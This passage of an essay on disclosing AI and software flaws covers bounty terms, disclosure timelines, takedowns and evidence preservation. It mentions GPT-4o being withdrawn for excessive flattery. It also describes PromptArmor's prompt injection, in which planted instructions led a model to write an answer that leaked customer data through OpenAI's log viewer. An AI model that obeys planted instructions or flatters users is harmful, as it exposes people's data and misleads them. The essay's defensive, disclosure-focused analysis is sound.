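Workspace Trust may well have blocked the attack, though Mindgard's write-up doesn't test this. But in August, *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a separate flaw that let a project run commands before Cursor had checked whether the user trusted it. Cursor fixed the flaw in three days and then closed the report as merely informative.

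#### Had Cursor already fixed it?

Mindgard last tested the flaw on 30 April, in version 3.2.16. Cursor released version 3.11 four days before Mindgard published its finding, but Mindgard had not tested that version. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Cursor patched the flaw shortly before publication. If so, Mindgard warned the public about a flaw that an update had already fixed.

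Cursor's statements made this hard to settle. A spokesperson told the news site Dark Reading that the company was "addressing this", according to *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* (Rudra, 2026). The forum post of 15 July mentioned no fix. In August, Cursor updated the post to explain that it had changed how the program finds the tool it needs, so that opening a folder no longer runs a planted copy. It told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

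The confusion affected customers. In a forum thread titled *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, one customer wrote that their security team had suspended Cursor after the disclosure. Press reports quoted the company as saying it had addressed the flaw on 13 July, but the customer couldn't find an official notice naming a fixed version. Cursor's staff later confirmed the change in the same thread and accepted the criticism of how they communicated it.

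Mindgard was right to publish. It had waited more than twice the usual disclosure period, given HackerOne six weeks' notice, and offered users advice they could follow. But it should have tested the current version first, which would have been easy because its demonstration required little more than opening a folder.

### When bounty terms forbid publication

Mindgard first reported the flaw by email and later joined a private bounty programme. Joining a programme can limit what a researcher may publish, because it usually means accepting terms that may require the company's permission to disclose a report. If the terms set no time limit, the company can prevent publication indefinitely by not answering.

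OpenAI's private biology challenges require a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may still need permission to publish even after the company has accepted and paid for a report, as Uzonyi found with the ChatGPT report.

A researcher who breaks a confidentiality term can lose the reward, access to the programme and the protection of its safe harbor. The company could also sue for breach of contract, though the breach isn't a crime in itself. These risks may well silence someone who can't afford a lawyer, even if the company would never have sued.

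Companies have a fair reason to want some control over publication, because they are paying for information that could harm their customers. Terms that also restrict the publication of rejected reports are much harder to defend, because a company that has decided a finding isn't a vulnerability can hardly argue that publishing it would put users at risk.

Before joining a bug bounty program that requires secrecy, a researcher should check when the secrecy ends and whether the terms cover rejected reports or earlier work. If the terms are unclear, they can ask for written answers. Reporting to the company's public security address instead may leave more freedom to publish, but it may mean giving up a reward, and some companies attach conditions to those reports too.

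### Choosing a date

Policies differ most on what to do when a vendor doesn't respond. The security firm modzero's *Disclosure Policy* provides for publication after 14 days if several attempts at contact go unanswered. Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days. Bringing in a coordinator is the better first step, because the message may have been lost, as happened at Eurostar.

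The table lists a suggested course of action for each situation, assuming the researcher hasn't agreed to stay quiet. The seven days in the first row match Anthropic's window for flaws that attackers are already using.

| Severity | Can the maker fix it? | Maker's response | Reasonable course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, with attacks under way | Yes or no | Any | Warn users within about seven days and tell them how to protect themselves. Hold back details that would help more attackers |
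| Serious | Yes | Answers and is working on a fix | Agree a date 30 to 90 days after the report. Extend it only for a specific reason |
| Serious | Yes | Silent | Try another contact, then a coordinator after about two weeks. Publish on the announced date |
| Serious | Yes | Rejects the report | Send any new evidence and retest the current version. Publish on the announced date, with advice for users |
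| Minor | Yes | Any | Publish after the fix or at 90 days |
| Serious prompt injection | Only the route to harm | Agrees to close the route | Allow the usual time, then describe the route without the working prompt |
| Serious prompt injection | Only the route to harm, or not at all | Plans no change | Tell users soon what could happen and which features to turn off. Leave out the working prompt |
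| Catastrophic, such as help with a biological weapon | Perhaps, in one model | Any | Tell every affected maker. Publish the failure and the maker's response, but never the prompt or the answers |

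## Why is public evidence removed, and what can a researcher do about it?

An employer may tell a researcher to delete published evidence of a flaw, or a platform may remove it after a copyright complaint or under its own rules. Even if the evidence stays up, the test may stop working when the maker changes the product. The researcher's options depend on who acted and why. For example, appealing to a platform won't help if the researcher deleted the post.

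### The deleted letter about DALL-E 3

In late 2023 Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft, found what he considered a way around some of the safeguards in DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. He did the research on his own initiative, but his employer sold products built on DALL-E 3 and had an observer on OpenAI's board.

In an account quoted by GeekWire, Jones says he first reported the flaw to his managers on 1 December, and they sent him to Microsoft's internal security reporting system. A reviewer closed the case the same day because it didn't seem to affect Microsoft's own network or accounts, and suggested he try OpenAI's website. Jones submitted the report there on 9 December and heard nothing. Five days later he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3.

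Jones describes what happened next in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, and in its attachments. He told his managers about the post, and his own manager soon replied that the legal department demanded he delete it immediately and would email its reasons later. Jones deleted the post and asked for the reasons repeatedly over the following month, but says he never got them.

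Only Jones has described this exchange in detail. In the statements GeekWire quotes, Microsoft doesn't mention the deletion, but says it had recommended its internal channels so that it could test his concerns "before escalating it publicly". An employer can fairly ask for that, but Jones had already used an internal channel, and Microsoft had closed his report within a day.

Microsoft may have had other reasons. The letter publicly disclosed that a way around the filters existed and still worked, and it came from an employee of OpenAI's closest partner. But it didn't explain the technique, and Jones wrote that the opinions were his own. He has said he doesn't know whether Microsoft wanted to avoid bad publicity.

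The companies also dispute the flaw. Microsoft said that Jones's techniques did not get past the filters in its own image products, and OpenAI said that the technique he sent did not bypass its safety systems. Jones stood by his finding and offered to help fix the flaw. The deletion of his letter doesn't show who was right, because a legal department could want a letter removed whether it was accurate or mistaken.

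Microsoft owns LinkedIn, but Jones deleted the post himself, so there was no platform decision for him to appeal. Because he had kept the text of the posted letter, he could attach it to another letter, which he sent to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general on 30 January 2024, 47 days after the post. By March, when he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, Fortune (2024) and other news outlets were covering the deletion as well as the images.

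### Copyright notices and the leaked Claude Code

A copyright owner can ask a website to remove copies of its code or text. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a site that follows the notice procedure isn't liable for its users' infringement, so it has a strong reason to remove material without first judging whether it infringes. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* states that GitHub "exercises little discretion" beyond checking that a notice meets the Act's minimum requirements.

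Anthropic used this procedure in 2026 for leaked code rather than a flaw report, but the case shows how a notice can affect people who have copied nothing improper. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 31 March that the company had accidentally released Claude Code's source code. Copies soon spread on GitHub, where users can make their own linked copy (a fork) of a project's folder (a repository).

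According to PiunikaWeb (2026), GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, including the first copy of the leaked code and all its forks. One fork, owned by a developer known as Theo, contained only a small edit he had proposed and none of the leaked code. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called this takedown an abuse of the DMCA and said it was illegal to send a notice for something that doesn't infringe copyright.

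Anthropic then asked GitHub to limit the takedown to the 96 forks listed by address in its notice, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said the wider removals were "not intentional". The reduced takedown covered one repository and 96 forks, according to PCMag, as quoted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. That is about 1.2% of what GitHub had disabled.

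Orosz was right that the takedown was too broad, but the legal claim is harder to support. The DMCA makes people liable for damages if they knowingly misrepresent that material infringes copyright. An honest mistake isn't enough, and Anthropic's quick reversal fits a mistake better than a plan to remove innocent people's work.

#### How one notice can affect thousands of people

GitHub used to disable every fork along with the original repository. In 2014 it began requiring copyright owners to name each fork they wanted disabled, because forks can differ significantly from the original, according to GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*.

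The current policy has an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories. GitHub may disable the whole network if the copyright owner swears that they have reviewed a representative number of forks and believe that all or most of them infringe. Anthropic (2025) made this statement in a March 2025 notice about an earlier copy of Claude Code. The notice listed fewer than 200 forks, and GitHub disabled all 438 repositories in the network.

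The exception is understandable, because no company can inspect thousands of copies while the number is still growing. But it means someone can lose a project that neither the copyright owner nor GitHub has looked at.

A researcher can best protect a report by keeping it separate from the company's code. Copyright protects the code but not the fact that it contains a flaw. A report in the researcher's own words that quotes a few lines as evidence is much safer than a full copy of the code, and US law may well treat such a short quotation as fair use. GitHub can't disable a single file, so if the report and a copied file are in the same repository, a takedown notice about the file can remove both.

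Takedowns don't reliably keep code secret either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a programmer used AI tools to rewrite the leaked code in other programming languages, which kept it available.

### GitHub's rules on exploit code

A platform can also remove evidence under its own rules. In March 2021 the researcher Nguyen Jang published code on GitHub that combined two flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program for running email servers. Chinese government hackers were already exploiting one of the flaws, according to Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github*. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took Jang's code down within hours.

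GitHub told CyberScoop that the Exchange exploit code broke its rule against "active" exploits. Jang argued that publishing the code would prompt organisations to install the patch. Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, defended the removal, saying that more than 50,000 servers were still unpatched and that the release was reckless (Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*).

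Tenable's *GitHub's Role in and Responsibility to the Security Community* argues against removal because attackers were breaking into servers around the world anyway, while defenders lost the chance to study the code and work out how to detect an attack. Tenable sells security products, so its staff are among those defenders. Its argument is strongest for cases where hackers already had a working attack, while Hutchins's is strongest for cases where they would have had to write one.

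GitHub's explanation fits the circumstances, but the decision looked self-interested because of who owns GitHub. GitHub could have eased that suspicion by removing exploits for other companies' products in similar circumstances.

#### What changed afterwards

GitHub revised its rules in June 2021, partly because of this criticism, according to The Hacker News (2021). GitHub's chief security officer, Mike Hanley, wrote in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) that the earlier wording was so broad that people could read it as hostile to "dual-use" projects, which can help both defenders and attackers. The new policy explicitly permits such projects and includes a right of appeal.

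Under its current rules, GitHub restricts research code only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when doing so would disrupt an attack that is using GitHub to deliver the code. Usually, people must then log in to see the material. GitHub treats full removal as a last resort, and tries to make restrictions temporary and to contact the project's owner. These rules would have given Jang a much better argument for keeping his code online, unless attackers were downloading it straight from his page.

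GitHub recommends that researchers label dangerous code clearly and include a file with contact details, so that anyone with a complaint can contact them first. npm, GitHub's service for distributing JavaScript packages, has stricter rules because people go there to install code rather than study it. Reddit, YouTube and X have their own rules, which also change, so researchers should check the current version before keeping their only public copy on one of these sites.

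### A ban from GitHub and GitLab

GitHub's terms, quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), allow it to suspend a user "with or without cause, with or without notice", and its research policy doesn't guarantee anyone an account.

In spring 2026 an anonymous researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published six Windows flaws in six weeks, without waiting for patches. The researcher blamed a breakdown in how Microsoft handled disclosure, according to The Hacker News (2026). Microsoft replied in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that it had not received the details before publication and that the disclosures had put customers at "unnecessary risk".

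The researcher's GitHub repositories disappeared around 23 May. Windows Central reported that the reasons for the GitHub ban were unspecified. The repositories moved to GitLab, a competing service, which suspended them on 26 or 27 May for hosting working attack code, according to Notebookcheck (2026).

The researcher alleged retaliation, and Microsoft had an obvious motive. But GitLab, which Microsoft doesn't own, made much the same decision a few days later. That makes it more likely that GitHub was applying an ordinary rule about dangerous code. GitHub still went further than its research policy describes by banning the whole account instead of restricting particular files. A public explanation would have made its decision much easier to judge.

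Computer Weekly wrote that a personal grievance against Microsoft seemed to motivate the researcher. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* says it is hard to tell whether the researcher was uncooperative or Microsoft was difficult about reports, and notes that the code was circulating anyway. Microsoft later softened its tone and, according to SecurityWeek, promised to treat all researchers respectfully, "regardless of past interactions".

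### Material that should stay down

Platforms should remove some evidence even if the flaw is real, such as a transcript with a stranger's medical details or a video of a chatbot explaining how to make a weapon. The researcher can usually replace it with a redacted version. If the platform removes that version too, the researcher has better grounds for complaint.

The platform may have to remove illegal images. Whether to remove personal data is less clear-cut, because a person whose address appears in a leaked conversation has a good reason to want it removed, even though the leak is a matter of public interest.

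### Evidence that nobody removes

A researcher can lose evidence of an AI flaw even if nobody takes it down, because the evidence often depends on a product the maker controls. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. The withdrawal helped users, but anyone who hadn't already saved an example of the behaviour could no longer get one from ChatGPT.

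A maker may also retire a model, or change it and keep the same name. A reader who tries the published test a month later and gets a harmless answer may conclude that the researcher invented the original answer.

Links to shared conversations can also stop working. The chatbot's maker controls the page and can change the sharing feature, and the link may break if the user deletes the original chat. Closing the researcher's account can erase the whole history at once, so it is best to export the records before contacting the company.

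### When does removal suggest suppression?

Suppression here means removing evidence to keep the public from learning about a flaw, rather than to prevent some other harm. A removal alone is weak evidence of this motive because platforms also remove material for being dangerous.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a platform wants to protect its parent company. If it does, it will certainly remove a working exploit. If it doesn't, there is still a 60% chance that it will remove the exploit under its ordinary rules. Learning of the removal should then raise the 10% estimate only to about 16% (0.1 ÷ 0.64). These numbers are invented, but the increase will be small whenever the platform would probably have removed the material anyway.

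The best evidence that a removal was improper is a request from the company that made the product, especially if it asks for the removal of a whole post when cutting one dangerous sentence would be enough. A copyright takedown notice for text the sender doesn't own would also be suspicious, as would a platform's decision to remove posts about one company's flaws and leave up similar posts about its rivals.

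Researchers can also test the platform's explanation by reposting the finding without the dangerous part. If the platform said it removed the original post because it contained working attack code, but then removes a plain description of the flaw too, its explanation looks weak.

Of the cases above, Jones's has the strongest evidence, because he describes a direct demand from a company with a commercial interest, and no explanation followed. The evidence isn't conclusive, since companies restrict what employees say in public for many reasons. In contrast, Anthropic was trying to remove its own leaked code, and it reduced the takedown when people complained.

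Some takedown notices are public. GitHub posts redacted copies of the legal notices it receives and replaces the removed material with a link to the relevant notice. Lumen, a research database, collects takedown notices from many websites. A researcher should check both before accusing a company, because the complaint may have come from someone else.

### The US counter-notice

A person whose material is removed because of a DMCA notice can send the platform a counter-notice asking for it to be restored. A counter-notice is suitable only if the material was removed because of a mistake or misidentification. Theo could reasonably have sent one for his fork, but someone hosting the leaked Claude Code could not.

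The DMCA requires a counter-notice to contain:

- the user's physical or electronic signature
- a description of the removed material and where it was
- a statement under penalty of perjury that the user believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake or misidentification
- the user's name, address and telephone number
- consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court, and agreement to accept legal papers from the person who complained

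The platform passes the counter-notice to whoever sent the takedown notice. Unless that person tells the platform they have gone to court, the platform must restore the material between 10 and 14 business days after it received the counter-notice. GitHub's guide gives this as "10-14 days", but the Act counts business days. The material therefore stays down for about two to three weeks, which can be a long time when customers need to know about a flaw.

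The address requirement is a serious problem for anonymous researchers. GitHub removes personal contact details from the copy it publishes, but it may give the full version to anyone whose rights are affected. A researcher who fears a lawsuit should talk to a lawyer before sending a counter-notice, because it gives the company their address.

Editing the material may be quicker. If a notice covers only part of a repository, GitHub gives the owner about one business day to remove that part before disabling the whole repository. A researcher could use that day to delete a copied file and keep the report online. An owner who misses the deadline can ask for one more chance.

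GitHub gives a researcher accused of bypassing a digital lock more protection than one accused of copying a file. It sends claims of this kind to technical and legal experts, tries to contact the project's owner before disabling anything, and leaves the material up if it can't tell whether the claim is valid. If it does take the project down, it offers to refer the owner for free independent legal advice.

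### Complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act

Researchers in the EU have broader rights, because the Digital Services Act also covers removals under a platform's own rules. The Act applies to services offered to people in the EU, including Reddit, YouTube and X, wherever the company is based. A researcher in the United States or Britain can't rely on it.

The platform must first give a statement of reasons. In it, the platform has to identify the facts and the law or rule it relied on, explain why that law or rule applied, and disclose whether it acted on a complaint and whether it used automated tools. A notice that only says "You violated our community guidelines" isn't enough. The platform normally doesn't have to name the person who complained, so a researcher may not learn whether the maker was involved.

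The researcher then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision entirely to an automated system. The researcher can strengthen the complaint by quoting the rule, explaining the public interest in the finding and offering to remove any unnecessary detail.

A researcher who is still unhappy can go to a certified dispute settlement body, an outside organisation approved by a national regulator. It normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for a very complex case. The researcher pays little or nothing. The platform must take part in good faith but doesn't have to accept the result, and either side can still go to court.

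Very small companies must give reasons but are generally exempt from the rules on complaints and outside dispute settlement. None of these rules would have helped Jones, even if he had lived in the EU, because LinkedIn hadn't decided anything.

| What happened | Sensible first step | If that doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| An employer orders a deletion | Ask for the order and the reasons in writing | Get legal advice, including on whistleblower protection |
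| A copyright notice covers the researcher's own work | Send a counter-notice | Get legal advice if the sender goes to court |
| A copyright notice covers a file copied from the company | Delete the file and keep the written analysis online | Publish the analysis somewhere else |
| A platform applies its own rules | Appeal, and offer a version without the dangerous details | In the EU, go to a dispute settlement body |
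| The post contains a stranger's data or dangerous instructions | Leave it down and publish a redacted version | Ask an independent expert to examine the original |
| The product has changed | Publish the saved records | Ask the company to check its logs for that session |

### How to preserve evidence

A researcher should save the evidence before reporting the flaw, because the company may change the product in response. Jones could republish his letter because he had the text, and he later sent Microsoft's board an archive of more than 200 images that had concerned him.

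Researchers should first save the raw log. For a test through a programming interface, this means the complete requests and responses, including the settings and any error messages, with the researcher's passwords and access keys removed. For an ordinary chatbot, it means the exported conversation and the files used in it. Researchers should leave the original log unchanged and work on a copy, because even correcting a typo can make honest evidence look doctored.

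A screen recording can show the page loading, the model's name and the answer appearing. It is more convincing than a screenshot because anyone can use a browser's built-in tools to change the words on a page before taking a picture. A determined person can fake a recording too, so it is even better to repeat the test on a video call while an independent witness chooses some of the inputs.

#### What a hash proves

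A hash, the short fingerprint that security companies use to identify malware, can also identify a transcript. With SHA-256, a common method, the word "hello" gives a hash that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter in a long transcript changes the hash just as much. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

The researcher calculates the file's hash and gives it to somebody else, who records the date. If the file produces the same hash a year later, it hasn't changed since that date. That person doesn't need to see the file, so the researcher can do this while the flaw is still secret. Preamble could have used this method in 2022 to show, without revealing the technique, that it had described prompt injection in May.

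The hash doesn't prove that the output was genuine. Someone could invent a conversation, calculate its hash and deposit it, and the file would still pass the check. The date shows only that the file existed by then, not when the conversation took place. A researcher could also hash 50 transcripts and later reveal only the most alarming one, so it is worth depositing a list of all the tests at the same time.

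| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | What the researcher says was sent and received | Whether someone edited it before saving |
| Screen recording | How the answer appeared on the screen | Whether someone altered the page or the video |
| Hash with a dated deposit | That the file hasn't changed since that date | Whether the content was true to begin with |
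| Independent repetition | That the product behaves this way | What it did earlier, if the product has changed |
| The company's own log | What the system received and produced | Whether the company has released the complete record |

#### Where to deposit it

A hash kept only on the researcher's computer proves very little about when the evidence existed, because the researcher can change the computer's clock. A trusted timestamping service will sign the hash together with the date. A lawyer or notary can also hold the hash. Posting it publicly is free, but the platform could remove the post. Depositing the same hash in two unrelated places mostly solves that problem.

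Depositing the files themselves is also sensible, since a hash can't recreate a lost transcript. The researcher can encrypt them and leave a copy with a lawyer, a university or a coordinator that has agreed to store it. The Internet Archive can preserve a public web page, but it is the wrong place for unpublished flaws or private data.

#### Redacting without weakening the evidence

Removing a stranger's name changes the file and therefore its hash. The researcher can record hashes of both the original and the redacted version, then let one trusted person compare the files and confirm that they differ only in the redactions. Nobody else has to see the name.

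A black box drawn over text in a document may leave the words underneath for anyone to copy, so deleting them is safer. Replacing a telephone number with its hash isn't safe either, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and a computer can quickly hash each one until it finds a match.

Data protection law may limit how long researchers can keep personal data, even in an encrypted original, so they should set a deletion date and tell the company what it is. Before that date, they can ask the company to preserve its own log of the session, which would be much better evidence that the output was genuine.

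## Does public attention get flaws fixed?

Public attention has got some flaws fixed, including some that reviewers had dismissed when they were first reported, but how often it works is much less clear. The best measurements come from ordinary software in the early 2000s and from face-analysis products in 2017 and 2018. For chatbots and AI agents, the evidence is mostly individual stories, and the ones people hear aren't a fair sample.

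### Publication and the speed of patches

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared how quickly vendors patched public vulnerabilities and ones that were still secret. They estimated that publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance each day of releasing a patch for a secret vulnerability, the average wait would be 100 days. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, the average wait would fall to 40 days.

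Vulnerabilities were not made public at random, so the public and secret groups may differ in other ways. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a Shape of Code blog post, reanalyses the study's data from 2001 to 2003. Before any adjustment, the public vulnerabilities went unpatched for longer than the secret ones. The post attributes this to people tending to report the most dangerous vulnerabilities privately, and to vendors fixing those first.

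After adjusting for severity and other differences, the post concludes that patches took about 35% longer when a vulnerability stayed private. That conclusion would support Arora and colleagues, but it doesn't follow from the post's own table. The post uses a Cox model, which here estimates how likely a patch is to be released at each moment. It describes private reports as coded 1 and public ones as coded 0, and gives the average effect of a private report as e^0.3, or about 1.35. A number above 1 means that the patch tends to arrive sooner, so the post either describes the coding the wrong way round or reads the result backwards.

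The effect also changes from year to year. For a vulnerability of average severity, the coefficients imply that a patch at any moment was about 2.8 times as likely for a private report as for a public one in 2001, 1.4 times as likely in 2002 and only 0.7 times as likely in 2003. According to the post, the model fits poorly. The reanalysis is therefore a good reason to distrust simple comparisons of public and private reports, but it can't confirm the original estimate.

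Even if the original estimate is right, it concerns publication rather than public attention, and most vulnerabilities in public databases never make the news. Vendors in those years also shipped software that customers ran themselves, so publication put the customers' machines at risk. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers faces different pressures, and there is no good reason to expect the same multiplier.

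### Face-analysis products before and after an audit

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify faces as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include many women and many people with darker skin. All three products misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men.

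The researchers borrowed their disclosure method from software security. On 19 December 2017, they sent the companies the paper with the company names left out. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies 52 days later, on 9 February 2018.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

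| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

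All three companies in the first audit had released new versions of their products. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. They barely changed for lighter-skinned men, because their error rates were already low.

#### Was it the publicity?

The table is strong evidence of a change at the three named companies, but weaker evidence about Amazon and Kairos, because nobody tested them in 2017. They may have been improving quickly too. Their overall error rates in 2018 were already lower than IBM's and Megvii's had been in 2017.

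The study also covered only five companies, and the researchers had reasons for choosing each one. They added Amazon after learning that police used its product, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos's founder took the problem seriously and said so in print, but the product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

The dates also make it unclear how much publicity mattered. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the paper and only two weeks after the newspaper article. That is very little time to build and test a new model, so IBM had probably started work during the private period. Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days, including more than four months after the article. The audit measured the combined effect of a private warning, the prospect of appearing beside competitors, and the press coverage, so nobody can tell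 how much each contributed. Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several rivals at once helped, since none would want to be left behind. That is plausible, but they had no group of companies named alone for comparison.

#### What exactly got better?

A company can improve its score without improving the product as much as the score suggests. The researchers hadn't released their photographs, so the companies couldn't train on them, but the paper described the test in enough detail for IBM to build its own version. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up audit found 16.97%.

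Most of this difference probably arises because IBM counted only answers that its product gave with at least 99% confidence, while the audit counted every answer. The audit's figure is more useful to anyone except a customer who discards answers below that threshold.

The improvement was also limited to guessing a person's gender, and getting better at that doesn't fix errors in checking whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, tested 189 algorithms, including ones that do this check. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

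One of the repairs also did some harm. IBM built a new database of a million faces, informed by its contact with Buolamwini, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). IBM took the photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and the people in them had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) later warned that well-intentioned audits can harm the people they are supposed to protect.

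### Amazon rejects the findings

The follow-up audit had tested Amazon's Rekognition, and in January 2019 Amazon called the audit misleading. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud-computing business (AWS), set out the objections in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Buolamwini answered in a long public post, which Biometric Update summarises in *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

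| Amazon's objection | Buolamwini's reply |
|---|---|
| The audit tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and not facial recognition, which matches a face to a person | Every system that analyses faces needs checking, and police can use gender to narrow a search |
| The audit didn't state a confidence threshold, and police should use 99% | A system can be confident and wrong, and users often keep the default settings |
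| The audit used an outdated version, from before improvements in November | Some customers may still use older versions, so Amazon should say how many have switched |
| Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images found no significant difference between ethnic groups | Amazon gave too little information about the images for anyone to judge the test |

Amazon was right that guessing gender and identifying a suspect are different tasks. The researchers had contributed to the confusion by writing that they wanted to expose weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products". In *Note to Press* (2019), the technology policy think tank ITIF blamed news outlets for conflating the two technologies and called the allegations "more fiction than fact".

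But the distinction doesn't refute the finding, because Amazon also sold the gender classifier, which misclassified nearly a third of the darker-skinned women in the test. Wood wrote that Amazon couldn't reproduce the result, but the test he described used a newer version of the product and different photographs. It could show that the product had since improved, but not that the audit had been wrong.

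A sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, told the news site Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. It later clarified that officers treated the results only as leads. Amazon could fairly reply that the office had ignored its advice, but its point about confidence is still a weak defence because customers can ignore the safeguard.

The two sides also disagreed about who had failed to respond. Wood complained that the researchers hadn't accepted Amazon's offers to work together. Buolamwini said she hadn't heard back from Amazon, and that the product was no better when she and a co-author retested it a couple of months later, according to SBS's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased*.

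#### Support from better-known researchers

Deborah Raji was a fourth-year undergraduate when the audit appeared, and had done the work as a summer intern at MIT, according to U of T Engineering. That spring a group of researchers published an open letter rebutting Amazon's criticism and asking it to stop selling Rekognition to police. The group had 26 members, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, including Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business. It later grew to about 45, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*.

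The signatures made it much harder to treat the audit as a student's mistake, although they added no new measurements. Amazon could no longer suggest that only people without experience of its systems took the criticism seriously.

In June 2020, more than sixteen months after the audit, Amazon announced that it would pause police use of Rekognition for at least a year. Mass protests over racism and policing were under way, and IBM left the face-recognition business the same month. The audit had given campaigners and legislators evidence, but the protests are a more obvious reason for the timing.

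Nobody seems to have run a similar before-and-after comparison for chatbots or AI agents. It would be harder because a maker can change its model every few weeks, so any improvement might be unrelated to the published flaw.

### The flaw in OpenAI's log viewer

In November 2025 the AI security firm PromptArmor reported a flaw in OpenAI's log viewer, a page where developers who build products on OpenAI's models can read past conversations. The viewer displayed stored answers with their formatting and automatically loaded any images they contained from outside websites. Loading an image sends a request to the website that hosts it, and that request can carry private data.

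PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a demonstration with a mock tool for checking bank customers' identities. One of the tool's six sources of information contained an attacker's hidden instructions. These made the model write an answer that would send a customer's details to the attacker as soon as it was displayed. The tool blocked the answer as malicious. But when a developer opened the log to find out what had gone wrong, OpenAI's page displayed the blocked answer and the details leaked.

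PromptArmor submitted the report through Bugcrowd on 17 November and sent steps to reproduce the flaw three days later. It answered further questions on 24, 25 and 26 November. On 4 December a reviewer closed the report as not applicable, so PromptArmor published an article to warn OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI reopened the report on 22 January 2026, 66 days after the first submission, and indicated that a fix was under way. According to an update to the article, OpenAI hadn't seen the original report because Bugcrowd had handled it, and OpenAI confirmed the flaw after seeing the article. PromptArmor is the only source for this exchange, and its timeline ends before any fix.

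If the update is accurate, the article worked by putting the report in front of somebody who could recognise the problem, not by forcing a reluctant company to act. Lovable's quick fix in April 2026, after outside reviewers had closed several reports, seems to have come about the same way. Publicity is a risky way to reach a company, since attackers can read it too. A second look by the company's own staff might have achieved as much in December. But a researcher with a closed report usually can't tell whether the company has decided against a fix or has never heard of the flaw.

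#### What other programmers thought

The article drew a mixed response on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Some commenters thought the flaw was real and easy to fix, because a log viewer doesn't need to load images from strangers' websites. Others thought the attack was far-fetched, because it depends on planted text, private data in the same product, and a developer who later opens the right log. A few blamed the developers for giving OpenAI private data.

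At least one of the sceptics misunderstood who the attacker was. He pictured a user asking a chatbot to send back the user's own details, but the attacker in the demonstration was an outsider who had planted instructions in a web page. PromptArmor's article now has a note near the top that explains this.

Another commenter accepted the flaw but found the article annoying because it read like marketing and took too long to say what was wrong. The commenter also suspected that PromptArmor might have left out something important, since the report had been closed as not applicable. Mistakenly rejecting a valid report can make the published finding less believable, because readers reasonably assume that the reviewer had a reason.

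Another commenter claimed to have reported a data leak in Agent Builder, OpenAI's tool for making AI agents, in December, and said a reviewer closed that report as not applicable too. Nobody in the discussion confirmed this, but PromptArmor lists Agent Builder's preview screen among the other places where it found the flaw. If the claim is true, OpenAI missed a second chance to learn of the problem.

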